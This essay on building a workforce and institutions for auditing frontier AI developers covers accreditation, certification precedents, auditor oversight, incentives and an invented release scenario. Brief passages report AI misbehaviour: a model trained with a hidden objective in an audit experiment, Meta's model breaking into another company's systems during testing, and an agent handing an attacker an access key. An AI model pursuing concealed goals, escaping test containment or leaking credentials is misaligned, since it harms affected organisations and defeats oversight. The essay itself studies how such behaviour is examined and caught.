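An examiner can do little with a legal right of access if it lacks the staff to carry out examinations. Examining a frontier developer takes people from several professions, and developers are trying to hire many of the same people.

### Who has the skills

An examination needs machine-learning researchers to draw out what a model can do, and biologists or chemists to judge whether its answers would help someone make a weapon. Security specialists attack the safeguards and check who can copy the model's files. Auditors sample records and trace claims to their evidence, and lawyers work out what the statute or contract requires.

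Examiners can find some faults only by combining expertise from different fields. OpenAI credits CAISI's successful attack on ChatGPT Agent to a team that knew both cybersecurity and AI agents.

No type of organisation has all of these skills. METR and Apollo Research are strong in machine learning, and SecureBio in biology. Government institutes can use classified information, and testing companies such as UL Solutions know how to run laboratories and inspect factories. The four largest accounting firms together employ about 1.5 million people and routinely audit companies against written rules, but few of their staff have tried to jailbreak a model.

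James and Chase Malackowski, who have an interest in the answer because they run an AI assurance company, ask in The Korea Times who will carry out the Illinois audits. They point out that the act creates no licence, registry or disciplinary board for auditors. Accounting firms know the kind of audit the act requires but would have to build frontier AI expertise into their methods. Evaluation laboratories have that expertise but test models rather than attest to compliance. They also claim that the act rules out laboratories with research ties to a developer. That seems too strong, because the act forbids financial interests, not research relationships. A large gift of computing credits might count as a financial interest, however.

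Brundage and colleagues propose combining these organisations under a lead auditor, who would take responsibility for the whole audit and bring in specialists as subcontractors. They also suggest that lead auditors sign the findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing. A signature would also make it riskier for a well-known firm to lend its name to work it barely supervised.

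### More money than candidates

METR had around 35 employees when Beth Barnes told Business Insider that it was struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* She said the problem was talent, not money. METR's finances support her claim, since its $71 million in new commitments would pay for about 100 researchers for a year if each cost $700,000 including overheads.

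Salaries have risen quickly. An early METR advertisement, apparently from 2023, offered $158,000 to $276,000. In March 2026, METR advertised the job of *Member of Technical Staff, Research* at $250,000 to $450,000, and Business Standard mentions later posts at up to $503,000. METR calls its base salaries competitive with those of the top AI laboratories, but as a nonprofit it has no stock to offer. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee.

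Government pay is much lower. The ordinary American federal scale stops just below $200,000. At $300,000 per person including overheads, CAISI's whole $15 million budget would pay for 50 staff and leave nothing for computing. CAISI has also struggled to keep a leader. Transformer reported in April that Chris Fall would take over as director, but by November the centre again had no permanent head.

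METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions hiring from leading PhD programmes and giving full-time jobs to some of its contractors, which brings new people into the work. Hiring from another examiner strengthens the new employer but doesn't give the field more examiners. For example, Ryan Greenblatt, who investigated the Hugging Face break-in and spent years at Redwood Research, now appears on METR's list of technical staff. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced more hiring in the second half of the year, so the same candidates may have several offers.

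### How many examiners would the laws need?

The Illinois act sets thresholds instead of naming companies, so the number of developers it covers is uncertain. Eight is a reasonable working figure, based on METR's February 2025 list of companies with published frontier safety policies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Some of these may not meet the thresholds, and others, such as a large Chinese developer with users in Illinois, may meet them without being on the list.

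Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, or two person-years of work. METR has six people at Anthropic with no announced end date. The table applies these team sizes, and a larger one, to eight developers. The last column adds a second team that repeats a fifth of the work, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

| Team for each developer | Person-years needed annually | With a fifth of the work repeated |
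|---|---|---|
| Six people for four months | 16 | 19 |
| Six people all year | 48 | 58 |
| Twenty people all year | 160 | 192 |

In late November, METR named 25 technical staff on its website. The smallest scheme would need the equivalent of about two thirds of them, and keeping six people at each developer all year would take nearly twice as many as METR has. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, but they work for a foreign government and are already busy.

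The Illinois audit is probably feasible, because much of it consists of checking whether a company followed its own rules. If accountants and lawyers filled four of the six places on each four-month team, eight audits would need only about five person-years from frontier specialists. California's recommendations and the FRONTIER Act would strain the supply of specialists much more, because assessing whether safeguards are good enough takes far more of their time. The shortage could also be worse than an annual average suggests if developers all want their audits in the same month.

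### Can six people examine Anthropic?

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that Anthropic's comparison of METR's team to resident bank examiners works against Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said. Large banks have rotating teams of resident examiners, and regulators have examined these banks for decades. Krell expects METR's six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, and he thinks their findings should be treated as results from a pilot.

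METR's six is not absurdly few compared with the number of examiners regulators place at JPMorgan Chase and American nuclear plants, relative to the size of the bank and per plant. The New York Times reported in 2012 that about 70 staff from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and 40 from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York worked inside JPMorgan. The bank had roughly 260,000 employees, or about 2,400 for each examiner. METR's six would be a larger share of Anthropic's workforce unless Anthropic had more than about 14,000 employees. American nuclear plants typically have only about two resident inspectors each.

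Resident inspectors at a nuclear plant can call on specialists in a regional office, and they check a familiar type of machine against detailed rules. METR's team has to read a lot of unfamiliar material and also design its own tests. If it can read a random 5% of the relevant documents, it has a 5% chance of finding a problem that only one document mentions. If 20 documents mention the problem, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. A team of six could therefore easily notice that staff often ignore a safety rule, but could miss one filter that somebody forgot to switch on.

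Hiring more examiners doesn't guarantee that any of them will check the part of the bank where the problem is. JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion in 2012 on trades by its chief investment office, where regulators had put none of those 110 examiners. Banks also don't always fix the problems that examiners find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open findings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks.

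Krell is right that six people can't vouch for everything at Anthropic, and METR would be wise not to try. The team can examine a few questions well. Krell also suggests a good test, which is whether Anthropic lets the team grow as its models become more capable.

### Who accredits the examiners?

Accreditation is meant to spare buyers and officials from judging each examiner. A laboratory that tests kettles applies to an accreditation body, which usually assesses it against ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for laboratories. Assessors read its procedures, check that its thermometers are accurate and watch its staff work. The laboratory may also have to take a proficiency test, in which several laboratories measure the same kettle and compare results. The accreditation covers only named types of test, so the laboratory can't use it to certify lifts. Assessors return regularly and can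 withdraw the accreditation.

Accreditation bodies in different countries also assess each other and agree to accept each other's decisions. This lets a buyer in Canada rely on a German test, but even the accreditation bodies can make mistakes. TÜV Rheinland was officially designated when it missed the fraud at PIP, a breast-implant manufacturer.

Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for AI auditors, with a basic level covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and specialist endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. People without accreditation could still take limited roles, which matters when experts are scarce. They also suggest training graduate students and professors, many of whom have the technical skills and would welcome the income.

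A proficiency test for AI examiners could use a model with a planted fault, as Anthropic did in a 2025 experiment. Its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed. An accreditor could run similar exercises every year, though examiners who did well on planted faults might still miss ones that arise naturally.

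Accreditors should also check whether an examiner can run dangerous tests safely, because an examiner that can't contain a model adds to the risks it is supposed to measure. In August 2026 Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, Meta blamed Irregular, the outside company that ran the test, for a mistake that gave the model internet access. Meta has a stake in this account, since its own model did the hacking.

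### How NIST certifies encryption

NIST already helps run a certification scheme that could serve as a pattern for AI. The Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST started with Canada's government in 1995, covers the hardware and software that encrypt data. A module might be a chip in a memory stick or a code library that many programs use. American federal agencies must use validated modules when they encrypt sensitive unclassified information, so companies that want to sell to them have a strong reason to apply.

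The company that makes the module chooses and pays one of about 20 private laboratories, which a separate NIST programme accredits. The company first has its encryption methods tested on problems with known answers. The laboratory then checks the module against a federal standard at one of four security levels. It reads the code and documents, runs the module and, at the higher levels, tries to get into the hardware. It sends a report to government reviewers, who question anything unclear. If they are satisfied, they publish a certificate, normally valid for five years, listing the exact version and the systems on which the laboratory tested it.

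Laboratory testing found security flaws in 80 of the 164 modules in an early NIST survey. The makers presumably thought their products were ready when they submitted them, so this is good evidence for independent testing.

After the programme moved to a new standard, FIPS 140-3, laboratory reports commonly waited more than a year for government review in 2023 and 2024. NIST responded by issuing two-year interim certificates after a lighter review. Delays this long would be a problem for certifying frontier AI models, because developers replace them much faster than that.

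Patches cause a related problem. Suppose an agency uses version 2.0 of a module and the maker discovers a serious security flaw. The maker can release version 2.1 the same day, but the certificate covers only 2.0. A laboratory must examine the change and report to the government before 2.1 is certified. NIST has a faster route for security fixes, but in the meantime the agency has to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a safer version without a certificate. In 2025 FedRAMP changed its rules to let cloud providers use patched versions of validated modules while the patches await validation. That exception is sensible, and a certificate for an AI safeguard would need a similar one from the start.

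A narrow certificate can also mislead people. In 2010 the German security company SySS unlocked several brands of encrypted memory stick whose modules had been certified. The password software on the user's computer sent the stick the same unlocking signal whatever the password was. NIST said the fault appeared to lie in this software, which was outside the certified module. People who relied on the certificate to protect the data on a lost stick were therefore still at risk.

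Certifiers also depend on the standard they apply being sound. NIST once approved a method of generating random numbers that the NSA had promoted, then withdrew it in 2014 amid widespread suspicion that the NSA could predict its output. Executive Order 14409 already involves the NSA, and any AI scheme that does so would need to let outside experts inspect its test methods.

In an AI version of the encryption programme, NIST would accredit examiners such as METR or SecureBio, approve their methods, review their reports and certify a particular model with particular filters. Private examiners would do most of the work, which would suit an agency with few staff. But the encryption programme relies on tests with known answers, and nobody has such answers for whether a model would help a skilled attacker. NIST could reasonably begin by testing a named safeguard against a fixed set of attacks.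 NIST can't make developers seek certificates, so Congress or an agency with authority over purchasing would also have to give them a reason to apply.

### Why accountants lost the right to check themselves

Until 2002, American accounting firms reviewed each other's work. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a favourable review around the time the Enron scandal broke. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and WorldCom, another Andersen client, admitted a huge accounting fraud the following June. Congress responded in July with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which moved oversight from the profession to a new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

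The board is a private nonprofit overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Listed companies and stockbrokers fund it through a compulsory fee, so accounting firms can't threaten to withhold most of its income. Any firm that audits a listed American company must register with the board, which can fine the firm or bar it from this work. Inspectors visit a firm every year if it has more than 100 such clients, and most other firms at least once every three years.

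During an inspection, the board selects some audits because they look risky and others at random. Inspectors usually review only the difficult parts of an audit, such as how the auditor checked a company's revenue. They read the working papers and interview the people who did the work. The firm can respond before the board publishes its report. The public part describes audits with serious deficiencies but doesn't name the clients. The board keeps its criticisms of the firm's general quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

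In the most serious type of deficiency, the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence. Inspectors found at least one such deficiency in 40% of the audits they reviewed in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The 2024 rate for the four largest firms was 20%. These figures probably overstate the problem across the profession because inspectors look for risky audits. A badly supported opinion can also still be right. Even so, the rates are high for an industry with more than a century of practice, detailed standards and regular inspections. AI examiners have none of those advantages, so their error rate could easily be worse.

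Inspections seem to improve auditors' work. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those whose governments kept its inspectors out. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls. Countries that admitted inspectors may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the improvement in Gujarat after the researchers began to re-check readings. Oversight also reduced the number of auditors. More than 600 small firms left the American market between 2001 and 2008, and research by Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox suggests that they were generally of lower quality. AI has so few examiners that losing even the worse ones might leave some developers with nobody to hire.

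In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but Senate rules kept the proposal out of the final budget law. The SEC's new chairman forced out the board's chair that July, and by early 2026 the board had new leadership and a smaller budget. An AI body with the same structure could be independent of developers and still change direction after an election.

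### An auditor of auditors for AI

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar nonprofit for AI. It would write standards for auditors, accredit them, inspect their work and revoke the accreditation of those that did badly. It could also fine auditors or refer serious cases for prosecution. The government would have final approval over its standards, but the nonprofit could pay more than the civil service, which would help it compete for staff. Several governments might appoint and remove board members so that no single country controlled it. Much of the board would come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

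An oversight body could inspect an audit by giving a second team the same access and asking it to repeat the work. This is the best check available, but it requires more examiners, who are already scarce. Repeating one audit in five would be feasible with eight developers. A body the size of the PCAOB would be far too large for a field with perhaps ten serious examiners, so a small inspection team inside an existing agency may make more sense at first.

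Under the proposal, companies, donors, investors and insurers would pay for public reports on how much auditing capacity exists and how good it is, without waiting for legislation. The reports would come out at least every quarter and cover whether others could reproduce the audits, whether examiners met the AEF-1 conditions, and whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

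That last measure needs careful handling. Suppose two examiners each pass 90% of models. If they gave their verdicts at random, they would still agree

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of the time. An agreement rate of 85% sounds impressive, but it would be only slightly better than chance. Two examiners can also agree because they share a blind spot. The reports would therefore need to include tests with planted faults, where somebody knows the right answer.

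### Moving between examiner and developer

Examiners learn a lot by working for developers, and developers value people who know how examiners think. In the most damaging case, from accounting, KPMG hired staff from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, and obtained confidential lists of which of its audits the regulator would inspect. KPMG then reviewed the working papers for some of those audits again before the inspectors arrived. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

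Cooling-off periods make people wait before they move from an examiner to a company it examines. Under Sarbanes–Oxley, a firm generally can't audit a company for a year if one of its auditors leaves to become that company's chief executive or chief financial officer. Senior bank examiners face a similar one-year ban on joining a bank they supervised. In AI, Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of what became CAISI, joined Anthropic in 2025, soon after leaving the government. There is no evidence that the move was improper, but a cooling-off rule would have spared her and Anthropic questions about it.

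A strict rule could do harm because the field is small and many of the people who best understand a developer's systems used to work there. If they all had to wait two years before auditing it, their knowledge would be out of date. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees work on narrow technical tasks but not lead an audit. Lead auditors should hold no shares in the developer, and others on the team should disclose theirs. Former employees of private companies may find their shares hard to sell, so they might be unable to lead audits for a long time.

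A developer might also buy the firm that employs the examiners, which would largely defeat a ban on hiring them individually. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, relays a report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

### When the examiner is the weak point

An examiner with secrets from four developers is an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents in unusual detail.

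In March 2026, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. An app on the server, written largely by AI, had a fault that silently turned off the login check, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for the key that gave METR access to public models. The attacker used the key for three weeks, spending about $600,000 of credits.

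METR didn't notice at first because its own tests use so much computing. A developer had also given it the credits for free, so there was no bill that would have revealed the problem and no natural limit on spending. This is a practical drawback of free credits, separate from their effect on independence. The researcher had no access to confidential material, which limited the damage.

In the May incident, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models tried stolen passwords, sent deceptive messages to staff and used AI agents to search METR's systems for weaknesses. METR had accidentally exposed a database through its public website. The database was supposed to hold only results from public models, but it also contained some output from confidential ones. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had probed the same entry point, but METR found no sign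 that they discovered the flaw or took private data.

METR has since hired a head of security, separated its public website from its internal systems and tightened its rules on personal servers. It deserves credit for publishing an account that a less open organisation would have kept private. METR also holds a SOC 2 Type I certification, which covers the design of an organisation's security controls at one point in time, so it can't show that every researcher will follow the rules later.

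Developers now have a better argument for requiring examiners to work on company laptops and premises. That protects secrets, but it also lets the developer see what the examiner is reading. An accreditor could reduce the need for such restrictions by testing examiners' security, preferably by attacking it. Small examiners would find it expensive to meet this standard, since a security team costs about the same whether it protects one examination or ten.

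### Protection for an unwelcome finding

An examiner may soften its report for fear of a lawsuit. Suppose it earns $1 million from an audit, and there is a 20% chance that the developer will sue over lost sales if the verdict is harsh. If defending the case costs $2 million, even when the examiner wins, the expected cost of a harsh verdict is $400,000, or 40% of the fee. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors might refuse to examine the riskiest systems for this reason.

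An examiner who has no contract with the developer may break its terms of service by testing whether a model will help with a crime, and the developer can then close the examiner's account. Developers could fix this now by publishing rules for good-faith testing and promising not to retaliate against people who follow them. Software companies commonly make similar promises to people who report security holes.

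A legal safe harbour would give examiners stronger protection. Brundage and colleagues would limit it to those who test in good faith, disclose dangerous findings responsibly and don't misuse confidential information. The safe harbour should not leave victims with nobody to sue, as the FRONTIER Act's broad protection for licensed examiners might in some cases.

Financial auditing has a narrower model. Since 1995, an auditor who finds that a listed company has probably broken the law must tell its management and make sure its board's audit committee knows. If the company doesn't deal with a serious violation, the auditor must report this to the board, which has one business day to inform the SEC. If the board doesn't, the auditor must inform the SEC directly. Private parties can't sue the auditor over what it says in these reports, but they can still sue over a careless audit.

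The same division would work well for AI. An examiner that honestly warned a regulator about a dangerous model would be protected from lawsuits by the developer, but that protection wouldn't extend to an examiner that passed the model without doing the tests. The protection should explicitly cover embedded evaluators. California's 2025 law protects certain safety employees of a developer who report serious dangers, but a METR employee working in Anthropic's office doesn't clearly count as one.

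## One model release under the three models

The following case is invented. A developer called Alder plans to release a new model in two weeks. Alder claims that its filters let through no more than 0.1% of requests for help with cyberattacks. An outside examiner makes 3,000 varied attempts to get such help, and 60 succeed. That is a failure rate of 2%, 20 times the maximum Alder claims.

Alder's engineers think they can repair the filters in 30 days. The model should bring in $11 million a day, so delaying the release that long would cost about $330 million. Alder could also tighten the filters overnight, though they would then block many harmless requests from programmers. Or it could release the model on time and repair the filters while the public, including criminals, uses it.

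### If Alder agreed to the examination

In the voluntary model, the contract determines who learns about the 60 successful attacks. Under terms like those in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Alder's examiner could publish the 2% figure and keep the attacks secret. A more restrictive contract might let Alder remove the figure as well.

Only Alder can delay the release. NPR notes that developers sometimes disclose bad behaviour or postpone a model after an evaluation, but Alder would have to give up $330 million to avoid a critical report. It now has good reason to doubt the 0.1% figure, so it couldn't safely go on advertising it, but it could stop mentioning it.

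The examiner may also soften its report. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they need to be cautious if they hope to return.

If Alder had never agreed to an examination, there would be no finding. Outsiders could test the model through ordinary accounts after its release, but by then attackers could be doing the same.

### If buyers expect a certificate

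Now suppose an industry standard allows a failure rate of at most 0.5%, and a group of banks buys only certified models. The certifier tells Alder that its model has failed. The banks learn only that the model has no certificate, and may assume the paperwork is late.

Nobody can forbid the release. If the banks account for 20% of expected sales, Alder would lose $2.2 million a day by selling without a certificate, or $66 million over the 30 days of repairs. Waiting would lose it $330 million. Alder would therefore release the model with its faulty filters and bring the banks a certificate a month later. The banks would avoid buying a bad product, but a criminal could still use the model to attack them.

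A certifier could change this by penalising the early release. If it refused for a year to certify any model released with a known serious fault, Alder would lose about $803 million in sales to the banks, and waiting would be cheaper. The rule would also need to cover Alder's later models, since few models stay current for a year.

A developer that doesn't seek certification loses the same 20% of sales for as long as the banks require it, and the fault in its model stays hidden.

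### If the law requires an annual audit

An annual audit would not necessarily be under way two weeks before a launch. If one were, an Illinois auditor would check whether Alder had followed its own safety framework. The 2% would be a clear breach if Alder had promised to stop 99.9% of dangerous requests, but might not be if it had promised to use "appropriate" filters.

Alder could release the model on time in either case. Even if it received the audit report on the day of the finding, it would have 30 days to send officials a redacted copy, so officials might not read about the fault until 16 days after the launch.

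An independent verification organisation (IVO) under the federal FRONTIER Act would be faster, because it would tell Alder and the Commerce Department at the same time. Alder's reply would be due two weeks later, on launch day. The department would know about the fault before the public could use the model, but it could suspend the release only if it saw an imminent catastrophic risk, and leaky cyber filters probably wouldn't qualify. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) has said more generally that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

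Refusing the audit altogether would break the law and expose Alder to fines or a court order. The model could still go on sale in the meantime.

### If the model needs approval

An agency with a veto can delay the model's release until the filters work. Alder loses the $330 million whether or not it agrees with the finding, and a developer that never applied for certification couldn't sell its model.

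Josh Gottheimer's bill would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, and an extension would add 30 more. If the agency found a problem on day 16, it would have 44 days left with the extension. If Alder took 30 days to repair the model, the agency would have two weeks to test the repair. But MeriTalk reports that the bill permits release if the government misses its deadline, so a repair that arrived on the last day might reach customers unchecked.

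A veto also changes how people talk to the examiner. In a voluntary examination, an Alder engineer might mention a weakness she suspects but hasn't confirmed. If that remark could cost Alder $330 million, its lawyers will want to hear it first. Matt O'Shaughnessy of CDT told Jefferson Public Radio that assessments done to satisfy a law can make it harder to get the cooperation needed for deeper changes in a company. Requiring approval may therefore make some faults harder to find, although it is by far the strongest arrangement for dealing with a fault that has been found.

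| Arrangement | Who learns of the finding | Who can delay the release | What Alder risks by ignoring it | If Alder never agreed to be examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Alder; the public if the contract allows it | Alder | A critical report and a damaged reputation | No examination and no finding |
| Community standard | Alder and the certifier; buyers see only a missing certificate | Alder, under pressure from buyers | Sales to buyers who insist on a certificate | The same lost sales, and no finding |
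| Annual audit | Alder and the auditor; officials later, or at once from a federal IVO | Alder, except in an emergency | A bad report, and a fine if it broke a rule | Fines or a court order, but the model can go on sale |
| Pre-release approval | Alder and the agency | The agency | An illegal release, which a court could stop | No legal release |

### Two developers and the temptation to skip

Alder also has to think about its rival, Birch. Suppose each company chooses once a year whether to submit its models to examination. Profits are in hundreds of millions of dollars.

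| | Birch submits | Birch skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder submits** | Alder 10, Birch 10 | Alder 4, Birch 12 |
| **Alder skips** | Alder 12, Birch 4 | Alder 6, Birch 6 |

If both companies submit their models for certification, customers trust the industry and buy a lot. If both skip it, a few bad incidents scare customers away from both. If only one submits, it loses weeks on every release and its rival takes the customers.

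When Birch submits, Alder earns 12 by skipping and 10 by submitting. When Birch skips, Alder earns 6 by skipping and 4 by submitting. Alder therefore earns 2 more by skipping, whatever Birch does. Birch faces the same choice, so both skip and earn 6, although each would earn 10 if both submitted.

A buyers' premium of 3 for certified developers reverses this. Alder would then earn 13 by submitting if Birch submits and 7 if Birch skips, compared with 12 and 6 for skipping. An expected penalty of 3 for skipping has the same effect, since Alder would then earn only 9 or 3 by skipping. Any premium or expected penalty above 2 is enough, so a fine of 10 would work if the chance of having to pay it were more than one in five.

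One unit here is $100 million, so 2 is $200 million. The Illinois fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.01. A year of the FRONTIER Act's daily fines comes to $365 million, or 3.65, which would be enough to make both companies submit but wouldn't make them act on what the examiner found.

The companies might also manage without a premium or a penalty, because they face the same choice again and again. Suppose each submits until the other skips, and then skips for ever. Alder would gain 2 by skipping now and lose 4 in every later year. If the chance that the game continues for another year is *d*, the expected number of later years is *d*/(1 − *d*), so submitting pays if

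4*d*/(1 − *d*) > 2, which means *d* > 1/3.

That condition is easy to meet, which may partly explain why voluntary examination has lasted this long. But each company must be able to tell whether its rival's examination was real, and a developer that expects to pull far ahead may not care what the others do next year.

The table also shows why a company might skip certification when it can and still ask for a law. A rule that binds both developers moves each from 6 to 10. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI's chief executive has endorsed compulsory third-party reviews. A less flattering explanation is that large developers want rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The newsletter amuse on X reports that Vice President JD Vance said in September he was uneasy that frontier companies were the ones asking for regulation.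 A company could easily have both motives.

### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that every examination is done properly. If a lenient examiner passes everybody within a day, Alder can collect the premium of 3 without losing time to Birch. A premium large enough to stop developers from skipping the examination would also lead them to look for a lenient examiner.

The profits in the table also exclude harm to people outside the market. If each developer that skips causes 5 of such harm, total profit minus harm is 12 − 10 = 2 when both skip, compared with 20 when both submit. Alder's choice doesn't change, because outsiders bear the loss, but the case for a penalty becomes much stronger.

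The fine may not be enforceable against a developer abroad. Alder and Birch would still submit their models, but would lose sales to the foreign company during the weeks of examination. A buyers' premium works better here because a bank can demand a certificate from a developer in any country.

If Alder publishes the model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model without Alder's filters, so a certificate for the filters would not apply to those copies. The examiner would have to find out what the model can do without any safeguards before the weights are published.

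### Coverage against speed of revision

A developer and an examiner can change their contract in a week, but contracts cover only the developers who sign them. A statute covers all the developers it describes, though amending it may take years.

Suppose half of developers volunteer, and up-to-date tests find 80% of the serious faults in their models. If such faults are equally common in all developers' models, the voluntary scheme finds 40% of the total. A compulsory test does better even if it is out of date and finds only half of the faults. It does worse only if it finds fewer than 40%. This comparison overstates the share found by the voluntary scheme, because careful developers are probably more likely to volunteer and have fewer faults to find.

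The usual answer is to put the duty in the statute and leave the methods to someone who can revise them, as Hadfield and Clark propose with their regulatory markets. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for keeping today's technical standards out of the law.

Some technical details still have to go in the law, if only to say whom it covers. King would let officials lower the bill's computing threshold as well as raise it. He would also let a model qualify through high scores on official tests of dangerous abilities, and would count a developer as very large if it passed either the revenue or the spending threshold. These changes are sensible, but they would give officials more discretion over who has to be examined, which companies will dislike.

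### Strictness against small firms

Compliance takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue because much of the cost doesn't depend on company size. In 2004, American public companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, according to the Government Accountability Office (2006). The median for those worth more than $1 billion was $0.13.

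Rules can also keep new products from appearing. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after Europe's privacy law took effect, and that launches of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have had little value, but the result still suggests that a rule can do much of its economic damage by preventing launches, which legislators can easily overlook.

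Neither result transfers directly to frontier AI, because the privacy law covers tiny companies, which the proposed AI audit requirements mostly would not. The smallest developer that would need an audit under the FRONTIER Act has spent $1 billion on AI in three years, or about $333 million a year. A $1 million audit would add 0.3% to that, so the fee would be unlikely to put the company out of business.

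A developer with that budget spends about $28 million a month, so if it needed approval and had to wait a month for an examiner, the wait would cost 28 times as much as the audit. A shortage of assessors is the main concern of amuse on X. It acknowledges that the FRONTIER Act exempts small laboratories and requires the government to review each year whether there are enough assessors, but argues that a review of a concentrated market comes too late. It calls for assessors to publish their waiting times and give written reasons for a refusal, and for developers to be able to take valid evidence from one assessor to another.

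Portable evidence would also help across borders. Tech Policy Press points out that without agreed methods, a regulator in Ottawa or Singapore can't easily reuse an evaluation report written for the European Union's AI Office. A large developer can pay for the same test repeatedly, but the cost might keep a small one out of a country.

Governments can also cover some of the cost. The US Food and Drug Administration waives the fee for a small company's first drug application, and an AI agency could do the same. Lowering the standard for small developers would be worse, because a small company's model can help an attacker as much as a large company's can.

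### When the minimum becomes the maximum

A legal minimum can discourage developers from exceeding it. If the law requires 3,000 attacks on a filter, a developer that used to commission 10,000 has an excuse to stop at 3,000. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise".

A 2021 New York City law requires audits of some AI hiring tools. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites it as a warning, saying its scope appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. The others weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do.

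Car safety shows that companies can go well beyond a legal minimum. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, began testing crashes that strike only the front corner of a car. No federal law required cars to pass, and only 3 of the first 11 models did acceptably. But buyers could see the grades, and manufacturers redesigned their cars to avoid bad ones. Within a few years most new models did well.

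An AI law could allow the same thing by requiring a basic examination and letting independent examiners publish grades for developers that do more. This works only if the results are public and buyers care about them.

Congress can also turn a federal minimum into a maximum directly, by forbidding states to require more. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would do this for audits. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the bill so that it would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed. The change would greatly improve the bill for anyone who wants states to go further, but make it less attractive to companies that want a single national rule.

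### Does voluntary practice prepare a law or delay it?

One kind of certification scheme often becomes another, as when Germany's TÜV boiler inspectors took on legally required inspections and American cities wrote the electrical code into law.

AI safety frameworks have already moved quickly from voluntary practice to legal requirement. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul the following year, leading developers promised to write their own, and Koivula and Tlaie note that the commitments included support for outside testing. California made frameworks compulsory in 2025, and Illinois added the audits in 2026. Legislators could require something that companies had already shown they could do. They also kept the main weakness of the voluntary frameworks, which is that each developer writes its own rules.

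There is good evidence that voluntary programmes can also reduce the demand for laws. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on environmental policy with voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less keen on strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. An accord that most of the big developers sign is close to that situation. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* uses a formal model to reach a similar conclusion, that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays.

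In other experiments, however, public support for a law requiring changes such as a switch to cage-free eggs could rise when companies announced them, though the effect depended on people's politics. A company that adopts a practice shows that it is possible, and may draw attention to a problem that people had ignored.

The American record on AI fits either view. In July 2023, seven developers promised the White House to allow outside testing, and intended their promises to last until regulation covered the same issues. More than three years later, Congress has passed no such law. The promises may have made a law seem less urgent, but Congress is slow to regulate technology anyway.

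The White House Accord of September 2026 doesn't seem to have ended the demand for legislation. A one-page promise was probably not enough to reassure people after a summer in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems. NPR read the accord as a sign that the government would not regulate for now, but in an exit poll after the November elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The law firm expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models, though a Republican president makes the timing of those rules uncertain.

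Delay does the most harm when a voluntary scheme has no end date. Illinois passed its audit requirement about 18 months before the first audits, which gives examiners time to hire people and test their methods while developers still take part by choice. The state will have better auditors in 2028 if this voluntary work goes well, and the requirement will take effect even if developers let the work lapse.
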